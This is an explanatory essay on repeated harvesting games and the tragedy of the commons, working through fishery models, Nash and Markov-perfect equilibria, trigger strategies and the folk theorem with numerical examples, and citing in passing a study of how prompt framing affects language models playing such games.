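# The tragedy of the commons in repeated harvesting games: what theory predicts and what people and AI agents do

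## What a shared resource is, and how a game describes it

The tragedy of the commons is the overuse of a shared resource by people who each act sensibly in their own interest. A fisherman who lands another tonne keeps all the money from selling it, but everyone who fishes there then has fewer fish to catch. Economists call a resource a common-pool resource, or a commons, if it is hard to keep users out and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. Sea fisheries, open pastures and groundwater basins are examples.

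A harvesting game is a mathematical model of this situation. It specifies the users, the amounts each may take, and what each earns from every combination of amounts. One can then calculate how much self-interested users will take and how much they would take if they decided together. In a repeated harvesting game, the same users harvest the same resource period after period, and in most versions the resource regrows in between.

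### From the pasture to the fishery

William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist, made this argument in *Two Lectures on the Checks to Population* in 1833, before it was called the tragedy of the commons. He compared a private field with a common. A farmer who adds cattle to his own fully stocked field gains nothing, because the new animals eat what his other animals would have eaten. On a common, the new animals mostly eat what other people's animals would have eaten. Lloyd thought prudent owners would stop adding cattle at some point in either place, but that on the common they would stop later.

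Suppose ten herdsmen with herds of equal size share a pasture. An extra cow earns its owner 10 but eats grass worth 20 to all the herds combined. The owner's herd bears a tenth of that loss, or 2, so he gains 8 while the other nine herdsmen lose 18 between them. All ten are in the same position, so each has a reason to buy another cow.

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) gave the argument its name. Hardin, an ecologist, wrote that an open pasture might work well enough for centuries while war, poaching and disease kept the numbers of people and cattle low. Once those checks fall away, in his account, every herdsman keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. He used the pasture as an analogy for human population growth, which was his main concern. He later said that he should have put the word "unmanaged" in the title, since he had described a pasture without rules. The political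 scientist Elinor Ostrom argued against him using examples of communities that do make rules.

In Lloyd's account, herdsmen add too many animals to the shared pasture but eventually stop, whereas in Hardin's they never stop adding them. The calculation below shows that Lloyd is right for the simplest harvesting game.

In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, the Canadian economist Gordon (1954) approached the problem through the poverty of fishermen. He had surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island in 1951 and found that landings had not risen in years, although the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024, *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*). He attributed this to open access, meaning use without ownership or rules. New boats join as long as the average boat's catch is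 worth more than the cost of fishing, and they stop joining when the average catch only just covers that cost.

Four short equations carry the argument. The fish population P falls as the total catch L rises: P = a − bL. The catch depends on fishing effort E and on how many fish there are: L = cEP. Effort costs q per unit, so the total cost is qE, and the surplus is the catch minus the cost. Take a = 1,000 fish, b = 1, c = 0.01 and q = 2.5, counting cost in fish and effort in boat-days (these values are for illustration only). A single owner who wants the largest surplus and an open-access fleet then end up here:

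| | Single owner | Open access |
|---|---|---|
| Boat-days | 100 | 300 |
| Fish population | 500 | 250 |
| Catch | 500 | 750 |
| Cost, in fish | 250 | 750 |
| Surplus, in fish | 250 | 0 |

The open-access fleet puts in three times the effort to catch 50% more fish, and has no profit left after costs. Its last boat-day lands 2.5 fish, which just covers the cost of the trip, so the skipper has no reason to stay in port. But that boat-day adds only about 0.6 fish to the fleet's total catch, because other boats would have caught the other 1.9.

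There are still 250 fish in the water. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, emphasizes this difference between lost value and physical exhaustion. Hardin worried about exhaustion, while the economists before him worried about value, which users can waste entirely even if the resource survives. Karpoff also argues that Hardin got the cause wrong. He attributes the problem to rights that exclude nobody, and says population pressure is neither necessary nor sufficient for it, since two users competing for the best fishing spot can already waste part of the fishery's value. He quotes a 1919 report on Alaskan salmon, in which two government biologists noted that a competitor would can any fish that one canner spared for spawning. Karpoff has a good case about the cause, though he concedes that Hardin did name private property as one solution.

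### Stock, regrowth and sustainable yield

In Gordon's equations, which do not describe how fish breed, the fish population adjusts to the catch at once. The textbook version of the model includes a law of population growth. Parent and colleagues conclude from Gordon's and others' papers that the biologist Milner Schaefer connected the model to population growth three years later, although historians often credit Gordon with borrowing the law from biology.

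Schaefer's law is logistic growth. Call the stock S, the amount of the resource present at a given time (600 tonnes of cod in a bay, for instance). In one period the stock grows by

growth = rS(1 − S/K),

where K is the largest stock that the habitat can support and r is the growth rate when fish are few and food is plentiful. Growth is small when there are few fish to breed, and small again when the bay is nearly full. It peaks halfway, at S = K/2, where it equals rK/4.

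A sustainable yield is a total harvest that regrowth exactly replaces. With K = 1,000 tonnes and r = 0.4, a stock of 500 tonnes grows by 100 tonnes a year, which is the maximum sustainable yield. A harvest of 75 is sustainable at a stock of 250 or 750, but the lower stock is precarious. If a bad winter cuts it from 250 to 240, growth drops to 73, and a fixed harvest of 75 then drives the stock towards zero. A fixed harvest of 110 is not sustainable at any stock, because growth never exceeds 100.

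In Gordon's own equations, more boats always bring in somewhat more fish. Under Schaefer's logistic growth law, once the stock has settled, extra boats raise the yearly catch up to a point and then reduce it, because they keep the stock too low to regrow well. The catch per boat falls in a straight line as the number of boats rises, and this relation is enough to define a game.

### A game with four users and one harvest

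*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) used this example to test whether a pre-filled suggestion would influence language models' choices. The game's design is based on laboratory work from 1990, and its arithmetic is the same whether people or language models play.

Four users each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared pool, once, without knowing what the others will take. A user who takes x tokens earns

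x(2.3 − 0.025X),

where X is the total that all four take. The bracket is the reward per token. It starts near 2.3 and drops by 0.025 with every token that anybody removes, and at X = 92 it reaches zero. Beyond that the users lose money.

A user's payoff is what they earn. Taking 10 tokens out of a total of 40, for example, earns 10 × 1.3 = 13. A strategy is a plan for what to do in every situation that can arise. There is only one situation here, so "take 15" is a strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each user, in which no user can gain by changing only their own. If two drivers meet on a narrow road and both keep left, neither gains by swerving right alone, so both keeping left is an equilibrium. The social optimum is the plan that maximises the group's total payoff, such as the 100 boat-days that the fishery's single owner chose.

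To find the equilibrium, write Y for the amount that the other three take. The user's payoff is x(2.3 − 0.025x − 0.025Y). It is largest where its slope in x is zero:

2.3 − 0.05x − 0.025Y = 0, so x = 46 − Y/2.

This is the user's best reply to whatever the others do. If all four take the same amount, then Y = 3x, and x = 46 − 1.5x gives x = 18.4. The group takes 73.6, each token earns 0.46, and each user's payoff is 8.46. There is no lopsided equilibrium alongside this one, because the best-reply condition can be rewritten as x = 92 − X, which is the same number for everybody. (Players who must choose whole tokens have a little slack: their equilibria are combinations of 17, 18 and 19 that add up to 73 or 74.)

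A planner would maximize the group's total earnings, X(2.3 − 0.025X), by setting X = 46. That is 11.5 tokens for each of the four players, who would each earn 1.15 per token, for a payoff of 13.23. Each player would be more than 50% better off.

Yet self-interest would lead the four users to break an agreement to take 11.5 tokens each. From that point, a user who takes one more token gains 0.84, while the other three together lose 0.86, so the group's total falls only slightly. If the other three stay at 11.5, a user's best reply is to take 28.75, which raises that user's payoff from 13.23 to 20.66 and lowers each of the others' to 8.27. When all four take 18.4, none of them gains by taking more, because one more token would earn 0.46 but reduce the user's reward on the tokens already taken by the same amount.

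How bad the equilibrium is depends on the number of users. With n of them the same steps give x = 92/(n + 1), a reward per token of 2.3/(n + 1), and total earnings of 211.6n/(n + 1)². The optimum is worth 52.9 to the group whatever n is, and 52.9 is a quarter of 211.6. Equilibrium earnings are therefore

4n/(n + 1)²

of the optimum. The particular values 2.3 and 0.025 cancel out, so the fraction holds for any game with this straight-line reward. Ignoring the ceiling of 30 tokens per user:

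| Users | Total taken in equilibrium | Earnings as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 61.3 | 89% |
| 4 | 73.6 | 64% |
| 10 | 83.6 | 33% |
| 100 | 91.1 | 4% |

The second row supports Karpoff's remark that two users are enough for some waste. The last row is close to Gordon's fishery, since the equilibrium total approaches 92 as the number of users grows, and at 92 no surplus is left. The total never exceeds 92, however many users there are. Self-interested users who understand this game waste part of what the pool could earn them (more than half once there are six or more users), but they do not drive it into loss. Hardin's herdsman who adds cattle without limit must therefore be making a mistake or playing a different game.

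### How it differs from a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game

In the token game, a player's best harvest shrinks as the others take more. If the other three take 18.4 each, the best reply is also 18.4. If they take 30 each, the tokens are already nearly worthless, and the best reply is to take 1. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, a many-player version of which writers often use to describe the commons. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects, and defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Both therefore defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Players in the token game also end up worse off than if they had cooperated, even though no single harvest is always best.

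The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma is exact if the rules allow only two harvests, 11.5 and 18.4. Each user then earns more by taking 18.4 whatever the others do. The gain is 4.76 if the other three take 11.5 and 1.19 if they all take 18.4. Yet all four would prefer that everyone took 11.5. The prisoner's dilemma therefore describes the choice between the planner's harvest and the equilibrium harvest fairly well, but it describes collapse poorly. In a prisoner's dilemma, the worst joint outcome is for everyone to defect, which is also the equilibrium. If all four users of the token pool take 30, each loses 21, but this is not an equilibrium because any one of them would do better by cutting back.

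In a public goods game, players give instead of take. In the usual version, each player has some money and can put part of it into a fund, which the organiser multiplies and divides equally among all players. If each coin in the fund pays 0.4 coins to each of four players, the group gets 1.6 coins but the giver gets only 0.4 back, so a self-interested player gives nothing, whatever the others do. Public goods also differ from shared resources such as fisheries because using them doesn't leave less for others. A radio broadcast is still available to everyone else when one person listens to it, whereas a fish caught by one boat is gone for the rest.

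Some public goods need a minimum amount of support. Montero-Porras and colleagues compare one with the token game. Four players may each contribute up to 30, and if the group's total falls short of 60, the contributors lose what they gave. Everyone contributing 15 is an equilibrium, because anyone who gives less makes the group fall short. Everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, because no player can reach 60 alone. The players therefore need assurance that the others will contribute. In the token game, assurance that the others will limit what they take makes things worse, because it gives a user the strongest reason to take 28.75.

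### What a single harvest leaves out

Choices in the token pool don't affect what is available in future rounds. One can read the pool as Schaefer's fishery after the stock has settled, with tokens standing for boats, but this reading omits the years in which the stock falls or recovers, and the users never have to decide how much to leave for later.

Once they do, their choices depend on the discount factor, which is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a user gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. At 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year counts as 9 today. Suppose that 100 fish left in the water will become 130 by next year. A sole owner with a discount factor of 0.9 values those 130 fish at 117 today and leaves the 100 in the water, while an owner with a factor of 0.7 values them at 91 and catches the 100 now. A user who expects to share next year's fish equally with three others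 would get only a quarter of the 130, worth about 29 today even at 0.9, and so has little reason to wait. Regrowth therefore gives users a reason to hold back, but sharing weakens it. The prediction also becomes a rule for how much to take at each level of the stock, rather than a single number such as 18.4. That rule depends on r, K, the number of users and the discount factor.

Memory of past play also changes the prediction, even for a pool that refills completely every time. Users who meet again and can see what the others took can base their next harvest on it. Taking 11.5 is a mistake in a single round, but it can be a best reply in a long series of rounds if taking more today would lead the neighbours to stop holding back from tomorrow on.

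## Theory: harvesting when users respond only to the stock

Game theorists call a rule that depends only on the current stock a Markov strategy. A fisherman who always takes a third of the fish follows such a rule, and he takes more in a rich year than in a poor one, whatever his neighbours did last year. The rule "take a third, unless a neighbour took more last year" is not a Markov strategy, because the user has to remember who did what.

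A Markov-perfect equilibrium is a set of Markov strategies that are best replies to one another at every possible stock. Each user's rule must still be the best reply to the others' rules after a bad winter has halved the stock, or at a stock so high that it never occurs in practice.

If everyone else looks only at the stock, a user gains nothing by remembering past catches. Amir and Nannerup (2000) explain in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* that the others' past catches don't help predict their next ones. When everyone remembers past catches, users can threaten to retaliate, which makes further equilibria possible.

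### The Great Fish War

Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, worked out a Markov-perfect equilibrium for two participants in a fishery, with international conflicts over fishing rights in mind. The same method works for any number of users n. Measure the stock S so that an unfished sea settles at S = 1. Each year the users take their catches, and whatever they leave, R, grows into next year's stock:

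next year's stock = R^a,

where a is a number between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5, a remainder of 0.25 grows to 0.5, and one of 0.81 grows to 0.9. A user who catches x gets a payoff of log x, so each doubling of the catch adds the same amount, and a catch of zero is infinitely bad. Fishing costs nothing, and one user's catch does not lower the price that another gets. The discount factor is b. (These a and b have nothing to do with the constants in Gordon's fishery.)

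The calculation starts from what a slightly larger stock is worth. Suppose that everyone always catches a fixed share of the stock. If the stock is 1% larger, this year's catch is 1% larger too. The users also leave 1% more, which makes next year's stock about a% larger, and the stock after that about a²% larger. Adding up these gains, with the discount factor applied each year, gives

1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1/(1 − ab).

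With a = 0.5 and b = 0.95, ab is 0.475 and the sum is 1.905. A stock of S is therefore worth 1.905 log S to a user, plus a constant.

Now consider a user who is deciding how much to catch. One more unit of fish adds 1/x to this year's payoff, which is the slope of log x. It also takes one unit away from R. Since next year's stock is R^a, the remainder is worth b × 1.905 × a × log R = 0.905 log R to the user today, and losing a unit of it costs 0.905/R. The user stops fishing where the gain equals the loss:

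R = 0.905x.

Each user thus fishes until what is left is 0.905 times *their own* catch. A planner maximizing the group's total payoff makes the same comparison for all users at once, and stops when what is left is 0.905 times the *total* catch. This difference causes all the overuse in the model.

The rest is arithmetic. The planner divides the stock into a catch X and a remainder 0.905X, so the remainder is 0.905/1.905 = 47.5% of the stock, which is simply ab. With n users who each catch x, the stock consists of nx plus a remainder of 0.905x, so the share left is 0.905/(n + 0.905). Written with a and b, this is

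ab/(n − (n − 1)ab).

Two users take 34% each and leave 31%. The comparison no longer depends on S, so the same shares are best replies at every stock and the equilibrium is Markov-perfect. Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman (2007), in *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty*, derive the harvest rule for n users and prove that it gives the only equilibrium in which all users take the same fixed share.

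If the users leave a share w every year, the stock settles at w^(a/(1−a)). With a = 0.5 this equals w, so the second column of the table also gives the long-run stock as a percentage of the unfished stock.

| | Share left each year | Long-run yearly catch, % of unfished stock | Rise in every catch that would make up for the overuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 47.5% | 24.9 | – |
| 2 users | 31% | 21.4 | 12% |
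| 5 users | 15% | 13.0 | 73% |
| 10 users | 8% | 7.6 | 178% |

The last column compares each equilibrium with a planner's rule for the same number of users and the same starting stock. For ten users to be as well off in equilibrium as under the planner's rule, their catches would have to be almost three times as large every year, without depleting the stock further.

Overuse raises each user's catch at first but lowers it later. If two users take over a fishery where a planner has kept the stock at 0.475, each lands 0.164 in the first year, compared with 0.125 under the planner's rule. Each user's catch falls to 0.132 in the second year and 0.119 in the third, and eventually settles at 0.107.

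Greater patience hardly helps users conserve the stock. As b approaches 1, the share a planner leaves rises to 50%, but two users still leave only 33%. Each extra user raises the total share harvested, and this does not depend on logarithmic utility. Antoniadou and colleagues prove it for every game that has a single equilibrium with equal, fixed shares.

Levhari and Mirman derived their equilibrium by working backwards from a final year, in which two users split all the fish and leave nothing. With two years to go, the users leave 19% of the fish, with three 26%, and with four 29%. The figure approaches 31% as the number of remaining years grows. So even in this model, users who know which year is the last take all the fish by the end, and they start to run the stock down a few years earlier.

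### Catch plans fixed in advance

Much of the damage comes from the way users respond to the stock. When one of two users leaves an extra tonne for next year, the other's catch rises by 34% of whatever that tonne adds to the stock. Amir and Nannerup compare this with a fishery where both users commit in advance to a complete schedule of catches, in tonnes, regardless of the stock. Each user then gets the whole benefit of leaving more fish and bears the whole loss from taking more, because the other's catches stay as planned. The equilibrium schedules are the same as the planner's.

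Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could use this result by asking fishermen to submit catch plans and penalising any departure from them. A user has no reason to break an equilibrium schedule if the others keep to theirs, whereas holders of ordinary quotas often have a reason to exceed them.

The result requires that users affect one another only through the stock. In the token game, each token one user takes immediately lowers everybody's reward, so four users who had to announce their harvests in advance would still announce 18.4 each. Regrowth must also be predictable, because a tonnage that suits an average year is too much after a bad one.

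### Uncertain regrowth

Antoniadou and colleagues multiply each year's regrowth by a random factor that is independent of earlier years. In the fish war, this randomness doesn't change the harvest shares. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the random factor only adds a term to the payoff that no user can influence. The stock fluctuates instead of settling, but two users still leave 31% of it.

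They then show that this result depends on the logarithmic payoff. Their extended model lets users be more or less risk-averse than that payoff implies, and adjusts the regrowth law so that users still take fixed shares. When regrowth becomes uncertain, more risk-averse users leave more fish as insurance against a bad year. Less risk-averse users take more, because an uncertain return makes waiting less attractive to them.

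In the extended model, again with a = 0.5 and b = 0.95, two users with twice the risk aversion of the logarithmic case leave 62% of the stock when regrowth is certain. They leave 73% when regrowth varies with a standard deviation of about half its average. This caution does not remove the commons problem, because an additional user still raises the total share harvested. Among strongly risk-averse users, that increase is proportionally larger when risk is greater.

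### From overuse to extinction

In the fish war, users never drive the stock to extinction, however many of them there are. One reason is that tiny stocks recover very quickly in the model. With a = 0.5, a remainder of 0.0001 grows a hundredfold in a single year. Under Schaefer's logistic law, by contrast, a stock never grows by more than the fraction r in one period.

Amir and Nannerup also consider a resource that multiplies by the same factor every year. Setting a = 1 in the formula gives the harvest shares. With a discount factor of 0.95, the planner leaves 95% of the stock and two users leave 90.5%. If the resource grows by 8% a year, the planner's stock increases by 2.6% a year, while the stock under two users shrinks by 2.3% a year and halves every 30 years. (The paper swaps the two growth factors, but these figures follow from its harvest rules.) The resource would have to grow by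 at least 10.5% a year to keep the stock from shrinking with two users, 26% with five and 53% with ten.

Whether self-interested harvesting only depletes a resource or destroys it depends on how the resource grows when little of it remains and on the cost of catching the last of it. In Gordon's fishery, 250 fish survived open access because further trips would not have been profitable. Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger include such costs in a Markov-perfect equilibrium and find a tipping point that depends on the number of people relative to the cost of harvesting. A more productive ecosystem can support more people before it tips. In their model, a commons that has survived for generations without rules can be ruined when too many people come to depend on it, when its productivity crashes, or when harvesting becomes cheaper, for example because of a better net.

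### Several equilibria in the same fishery

The fish war has only one equilibrium with equal, fixed shares, but users might follow other rules, such as taking little while the stock is high and everything once it drops below some level. Economists have found that such rules can produce very different outcomes in the same game.

A small example shows why. A pond holds 20 tonnes of fish, and two users value each tonne equally, with a discount factor of 0.95. Each year, each user either takes 2 tonnes or races to take as much as possible. If both take 2, the remaining 16 tonnes grow back to 20. If one takes 2 and the other races, the racer gets 18 and the pond is empty for good. If both race, they get 10 each and the pond is also empty for good.

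If each user expects the other to take 2 tonnes a year, both hold back, because taking 2 tonnes a year forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40, more than the 18 from racing now. If each expects the other to race, both race, because racing brings 10 tonnes, while holding back brings only 2 and still leaves the pond empty. Both outcomes are Markov-perfect equilibria. Holding back doesn't require users to remember past harvests or punish each other, because the prospect of losing the pond is enough to deter racing.

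The value of leaving a fish in the water depends on how the other users will respond to the larger stock, and their response is itself part of the equilibrium. Different expectations about the others' harvests can therefore each turn out to be correct. This dependence on others' responses also makes the games hard to solve. Antoniadou and colleagues note that even with simple payoffs and growth laws, a slightly larger stock can cause a jump in a user's expected payoff.

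In *The Joint Exploitation of a Productive Asset*, Benhabib and Radner (1992) studied two users who have a maximum rate of consumption and, like those at the pond, value every unit equally. If the maximum rate is high enough, it is an equilibrium for both to consume at that rate whatever the stock.

*Markov-perfect Nash equilibria in a class of resource games* (Sorger, 1998) gives the exact condition under which such all-out harvesting is an equilibrium. It holds if there are enough users, if they are impatient enough, or if each has a large enough harvesting capacity. In the pond, a user who expects the others to take everything has no reason to save fish. If the others had only small boats, some of the saved fish would still be there next year, so saving might be worthwhile.

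Sorger also found a continuum of other equilibria if the resource is productive enough. All involve overuse, but some come arbitrarily close to the efficient outcome in both the size of the stock and the users' earnings. Dockner and Sorger (1996), in *Existence and properties of equilibria for a dynamic game on productive assets*, had earlier constructed infinitely many equilibria for two users. Those also involve overuse, but their long-run stocks approach the efficient one as the users become very patient. In the fish war's fixed-share equilibrium, by contrast, the gap between 33% and 50% remains however patient the users are. A prediction of persistent overuse therefore depends partly on which equilibrium one picks.

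Stock-based rules can even lead users to harvest too little. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, characterised all the Markov-perfect equilibria of games like Levhari and Mirman's and gave an example with underuse. Suppose that the pond can also stand at 24 tonnes, where the fish are crowded and breed slowly, so that each user can take only 1.5 tonnes a year without reducing the stock. Suppose too that both users would race if it ever stood at 20. A user at 24 then has three options:

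- Taking 1.5 tonnes a year for ever is worth 30.
- Clearing the pond at once brings 22.5.
- Fishing it down to 20 brings 6.5 now and 10 in next year's race, worth 16 in total.

Both users therefore leave the pond at 24. A planner would fish it down to 20 and let each of them take 2 tonnes a year from then on, which is worth 42 to each. The users keep more fish than they should because they fear what would happen at a lower stock. Dutta and Sundaram prove that Markov-perfect equilibria in their class of games always fall short of the best achievable payoffs, whether or not they involve overuse, so a large stock does not prove that the users have solved the commons problem.

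Akao and Sorger (2012), in *On the sustainability of a common property resource*, prove that almost any way a resource can develop over time, sustainable or ruinous, is a Markov-perfect outcome of *some* game. They also cite a model by Dockner and Nishimura in which competing users preserve a resource that a planner would exhaust.

The proof works by choosing a path for the resource and then constructing a game to fit it. In that game, users' payoffs may depend directly on the stock as well as on what they consume. The users must also be impatient enough. If stocks one tonne apart can lead to stocks L tonnes apart a year later, the discount factor can be at most 1/L², which is 0.25 for L = 2. In one of Akao and Sorger's examples, the stock moves erratically and the discount factor is about 0.011, so a payoff next year is worth about 1% of the same payoff this year.

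Theory can rule out many outcomes for a particular fishery once the payoffs, the regrowth law and the discount factor are known. In the pond, restraint at 20 tonnes stops being an equilibrium if the discount factor falls below 0.89, because 18 tonnes now are then worth more than 2 a year for ever. But knowing only that several self-interested people share a resource is not enough to derive a single prediction.

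### Many populations and one resource

The number of users can also matter less than the fish war suggests. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) models several populations, such as countries, that draw on one resource. One population is "responsible", meaning that its incentives would sustain the resource if it were alone. The others are "greedy", meaning that high consumption always yields the highest payoff in them. The leader of each greedy population chooses its extraction rate, and the leader's payoff is that rate multiplied by the level at which the resource settles. The leaders choose once and do not respond to the stock as it changes, so the equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium rather than a Markov-perfect one.

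The responsible population can restore the resource only up to a maximum rate, which is 1 in the numerical examples. If the greedy populations together extract at more than this rate, the resource disappears. Vahmian and Paarporn find exactly one equilibrium in which the resource survives and all the leaders choose the same rate.

How this equilibrium changes as greedy populations are added depends on the advantage that members of the responsible population get from consuming little when the resource is nearly gone and their neighbours also consume little. In the examples, an advantage of 0.8 keeps the resource at 28% of its maximum for any number of greedy populations. With an advantage of 0.2, the level falls as greedy populations are added and then settles at just under 9%. If consuming little is a disadvantage, with a value of −1.0, the resource dwindles towards zero.

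Even when the resource survives, the greedy populations share a limited total, so each one's payoff shrinks towards zero as their number grows. The same game also has infinitely many equilibria that destroy the resource. For example, if three leaders each extract 0.6, any two of them together exceed the limit of 1, so no leader can save the resource by cutting back alone.

Even the favourable equilibria are precarious. When there are many greedy populations, their combined extraction comes right up to the restoration rate, and slightly more would destroy the resource. At exactly that rate, the model allows a range of long-run resource levels, from zero to the 28% of the first example, and Vahmian and Paarporn assign the highest.

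## Theory: when the threat of retaliation sustains restraint

Users who remember past harvests can make their restraint depend on everyone else's. A user with a trigger strategy holds back as long as everyone else does and retaliates after a violation.

Suppose the four users of the token pool play round after round, with no fixed end. The pool refills completely before each round, and after each round everyone sees what the others took. All four follow the same rule: take 11.5 tokens as long as nobody has taken more, and 18.4 in every round after someone does. No court or regulator enforces the rule, so users keep to it only if doing so is in their interest.

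### The one-deviation test

A user could depart from this rule in endless ways, for example by cheating in every third round. Game theorists don't have to check them all. If users discount the future, it is enough to show that nobody gains by departing from the rule once and following it again afterwards. To see why, imagine a plan with several departures. The last of them is a single departure, so dropping it costs nothing. The one before it is now the last, so dropping that costs nothing either, and so on back to the first. (A plan with infinitely many departures fares no better, because discounting makes the distant ones almost worthless.)

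The test covers every situation that could arise, including those that the rule is meant to prevent. If nobody has cheated yet, a user who holds back earns 13.23 a round. The best violation is to take 28.75 tokens, which earns 20.66 once. From the next round on everyone takes 18.4, and the violator earns 8.46 a round. Cheating therefore gains 7.44 now and loses 4.76 in every later round. With a discount factor of d, those losses are worth 4.76d/(1 − d) today. Gain and loss are equal when

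d = 7.44/(7.44 + 4.76) = 0.61.

This is the critical discount factor, the lowest at which this trigger strategy sustains restraint. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later losses are worth 42.8 today, almost six times the gain. At 0.5 they are worth only 4.76, less than the gain, so the user cheats.

If somebody has already cheated, each user expects the others to take 18.4 whatever happens, and so does best by taking 18.4 too. Carrying out the threat is therefore in each user's own interest. Game theorists call a set of strategies a subgame-perfect equilibrium if each is a best reply to the others in every situation that could arise.

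The discount factor can also include the chance that the game continues. A user who discounts next period's payoff by a factor of 0.95, and sees a 70% chance of a next period, has an overall discount factor of 0.67 and holds back. If that chance drops to 60%, the overall factor is 0.57 and the user cheats.

For other numbers of users, recall that equilibrium earnings are a fraction e = 4n/(n + 1)² of the optimum, which is 64% for four users. The same fraction connects restraint with cheating: 13.23 is 64% of 20.66, just as 8.46 is 64% of 13.23. If cheating pays D, restraint pays eD and retaliation leaves e²D, so the critical discount factor is

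(D − eD)/(D − e²D) = 1/(1 + e) = (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n).

This gives 0.75 for ten users and 0.96 for a hundred. With a hundred users, each earns only 0.53 a round by holding back, while a violator can make 13.49 at once, as much as 25 rounds of restraint would earn.

Users who are too impatient to sustain the optimum can still sustain partial restraint. At a discount factor of 0.5, four users cannot sustain the optimal 11.5 tokens each, but they can sustain 13, because a user gains less by cheating at that level. They then earn 13.0 a round, 98% of the optimum. Even at 0.3, they can sustain 15.4 tokens each and earn 11.7.

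### The folk theorem

Game theorists knew that repetition makes many outcomes possible before anyone published a proof, so they call the result the folk theorem. James Friedman proved a version in 1971 that uses the trigger strategy above. If every player earns more in some outcome than in an equilibrium of the single-round game, players who are patient enough can sustain that outcome. In the token pool, his result covers every way of harvesting that gives each user more than 8.46.

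Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, replaced the equilibrium payoff with a lower floor, the lowest payoff that the other players can force on someone who responds as well as possible. If three users of the token pool take 30 tokens each, the fourth can do no better than take one token and earn 0.025. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that leave everyone above this floor, if there are only two players or the players' payoffs can vary independently.

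The second condition matters because harsh punishments also hurt the people who carry them out. Three users who take 30 tokens each to punish a fourth earn 0.75 instead of 8.46, so they need a reason to go through with it. Threatening to punish those who refuse raises the same problem, because somebody has to carry out that threat too. Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for three or more players is to reward the punishers afterwards.

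Rewards of this kind are impossible if all players' payoffs rise and fall together. In an example from Fudenberg and Maskin, three players each choose between two options, and everyone gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but they then get 0 themselves. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that no subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives players less than 1/4 on average, however patient they are. The token pool does not have this problem, because users can divide the harvest in any proportion.

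For two players, the proof uses a punishment that both carry out for a fixed number of rounds before they return to the original plan. If either player departs from the punishment, it starts again. The same design works for the four users of the token pool, who need less patience than they would under permanent retaliation. After a violation, all four take 25.3 tokens for one round, lose 5.82 each, and then go back to 11.5. A user who shirks the punishment by taking only 8.05 tokens earns 1.62 but faces another round of punishment. Shirking therefore gains 7.44, the same as cheating on the original plan. In both cases, the user loses 5.82 in the next round instead of earning 13.23, so the critical discount factor is 7.44/19.04, or 0.39.

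Rasmusen (1992) sums up the folk theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. Some of them are terrible. In one, the four users each take 22.9 tokens a round for ever and earn 0.23, well below what they would earn in a single-round game, because each fears being treated even worse after cutting back. In another, one user takes 30 tokens a round while the others take 5.3 each. Critics object that the theorem predicts nothing because it permits such different outcomes.

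The objection is right that the theorem does not predict which outcome to expect. Patience makes restraint possible, but users still have to arrive at it, perhaps through talk or custom, and the theorem does not explain how. The theory does rule out many outcomes when users are impatient. No threat can push a user's payoff in the token pool below 0.025 a round, so when the discount factor is below 0.36, no equilibrium of any kind keeps all four users at 11.5 tokens.

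### A known last round

If the four users know they will play exactly 20 rounds, everyone takes 18.4 in round 20 because there are no later rounds to protect. In round 19, nothing a user does can change what happens in round 20, so everyone takes 18.4 again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round 18 and every earlier round, so no one holds back in any round, even if all four value the future as much as the present.

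Fudenberg and Maskin already knew that this strong prediction did not fit observed behaviour well. They write that anecdotes and experiments both suggest that people often cooperate in long games with a known end. The theory can accommodate this in a few ways.

In some games, a single round has several equilibria, so players can threaten to play a bad one at the end if others overharvest. Players can't make this threat in the token pool, where a single round has only one equilibrium, apart from slight variations that arise because tokens can't be divided.

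Users may also be unsure about one another. Suppose there is a small chance that each of the others is committed to the trigger rule and would follow it even in the last round. Cheating early would then give up the chance of a long run of restraint. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that even a tiny chance of such commitment is enough to sustain restraint if the game is long, though it may have to be very long. If each of the other three users has a one-in-ten chance of being committed, the chance that all three are committed is one in a thousand, and the bound in their simplest proof comes to about 14,000 rounds of the token game. The bound is generous, so shorter games may also work. But the argument brings back the problem of too many equilibria, because different assumptions about what the committed players would do support different outcomes.

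People in a fishing village retire but the village carries on, so the group as a whole may have no last round. Tarui's *Common-Property Resource Use and Outside Options* models overlapping generations of users and finds conditions under which they sustain efficient harvesting. Older users still have something to lose if younger users can retaliate against them before they retire.

### Forgiving a violation

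Another weakness of permanent retaliation is that all four users would gain by calling it off. After a violation, each gets 8.46 a round forever, although each could get 13.23 if they all agreed to forgive it. But if users expect forgiveness, the threat no longer deters cheating. The one-round punishment has the same weakness, since all four would rather skip a round in which each loses 5.82.

The users can avoid this by choosing a punishment that does not hurt the punishers. Suppose they suspend the violator for one round while the other three harvest as they please. The equilibrium for three users is 23 tokens each, which earns each of them 13.23, the same as under restraint. The three therefore have no reason to end the suspension early or to depart from 23 tokens while it lasts.

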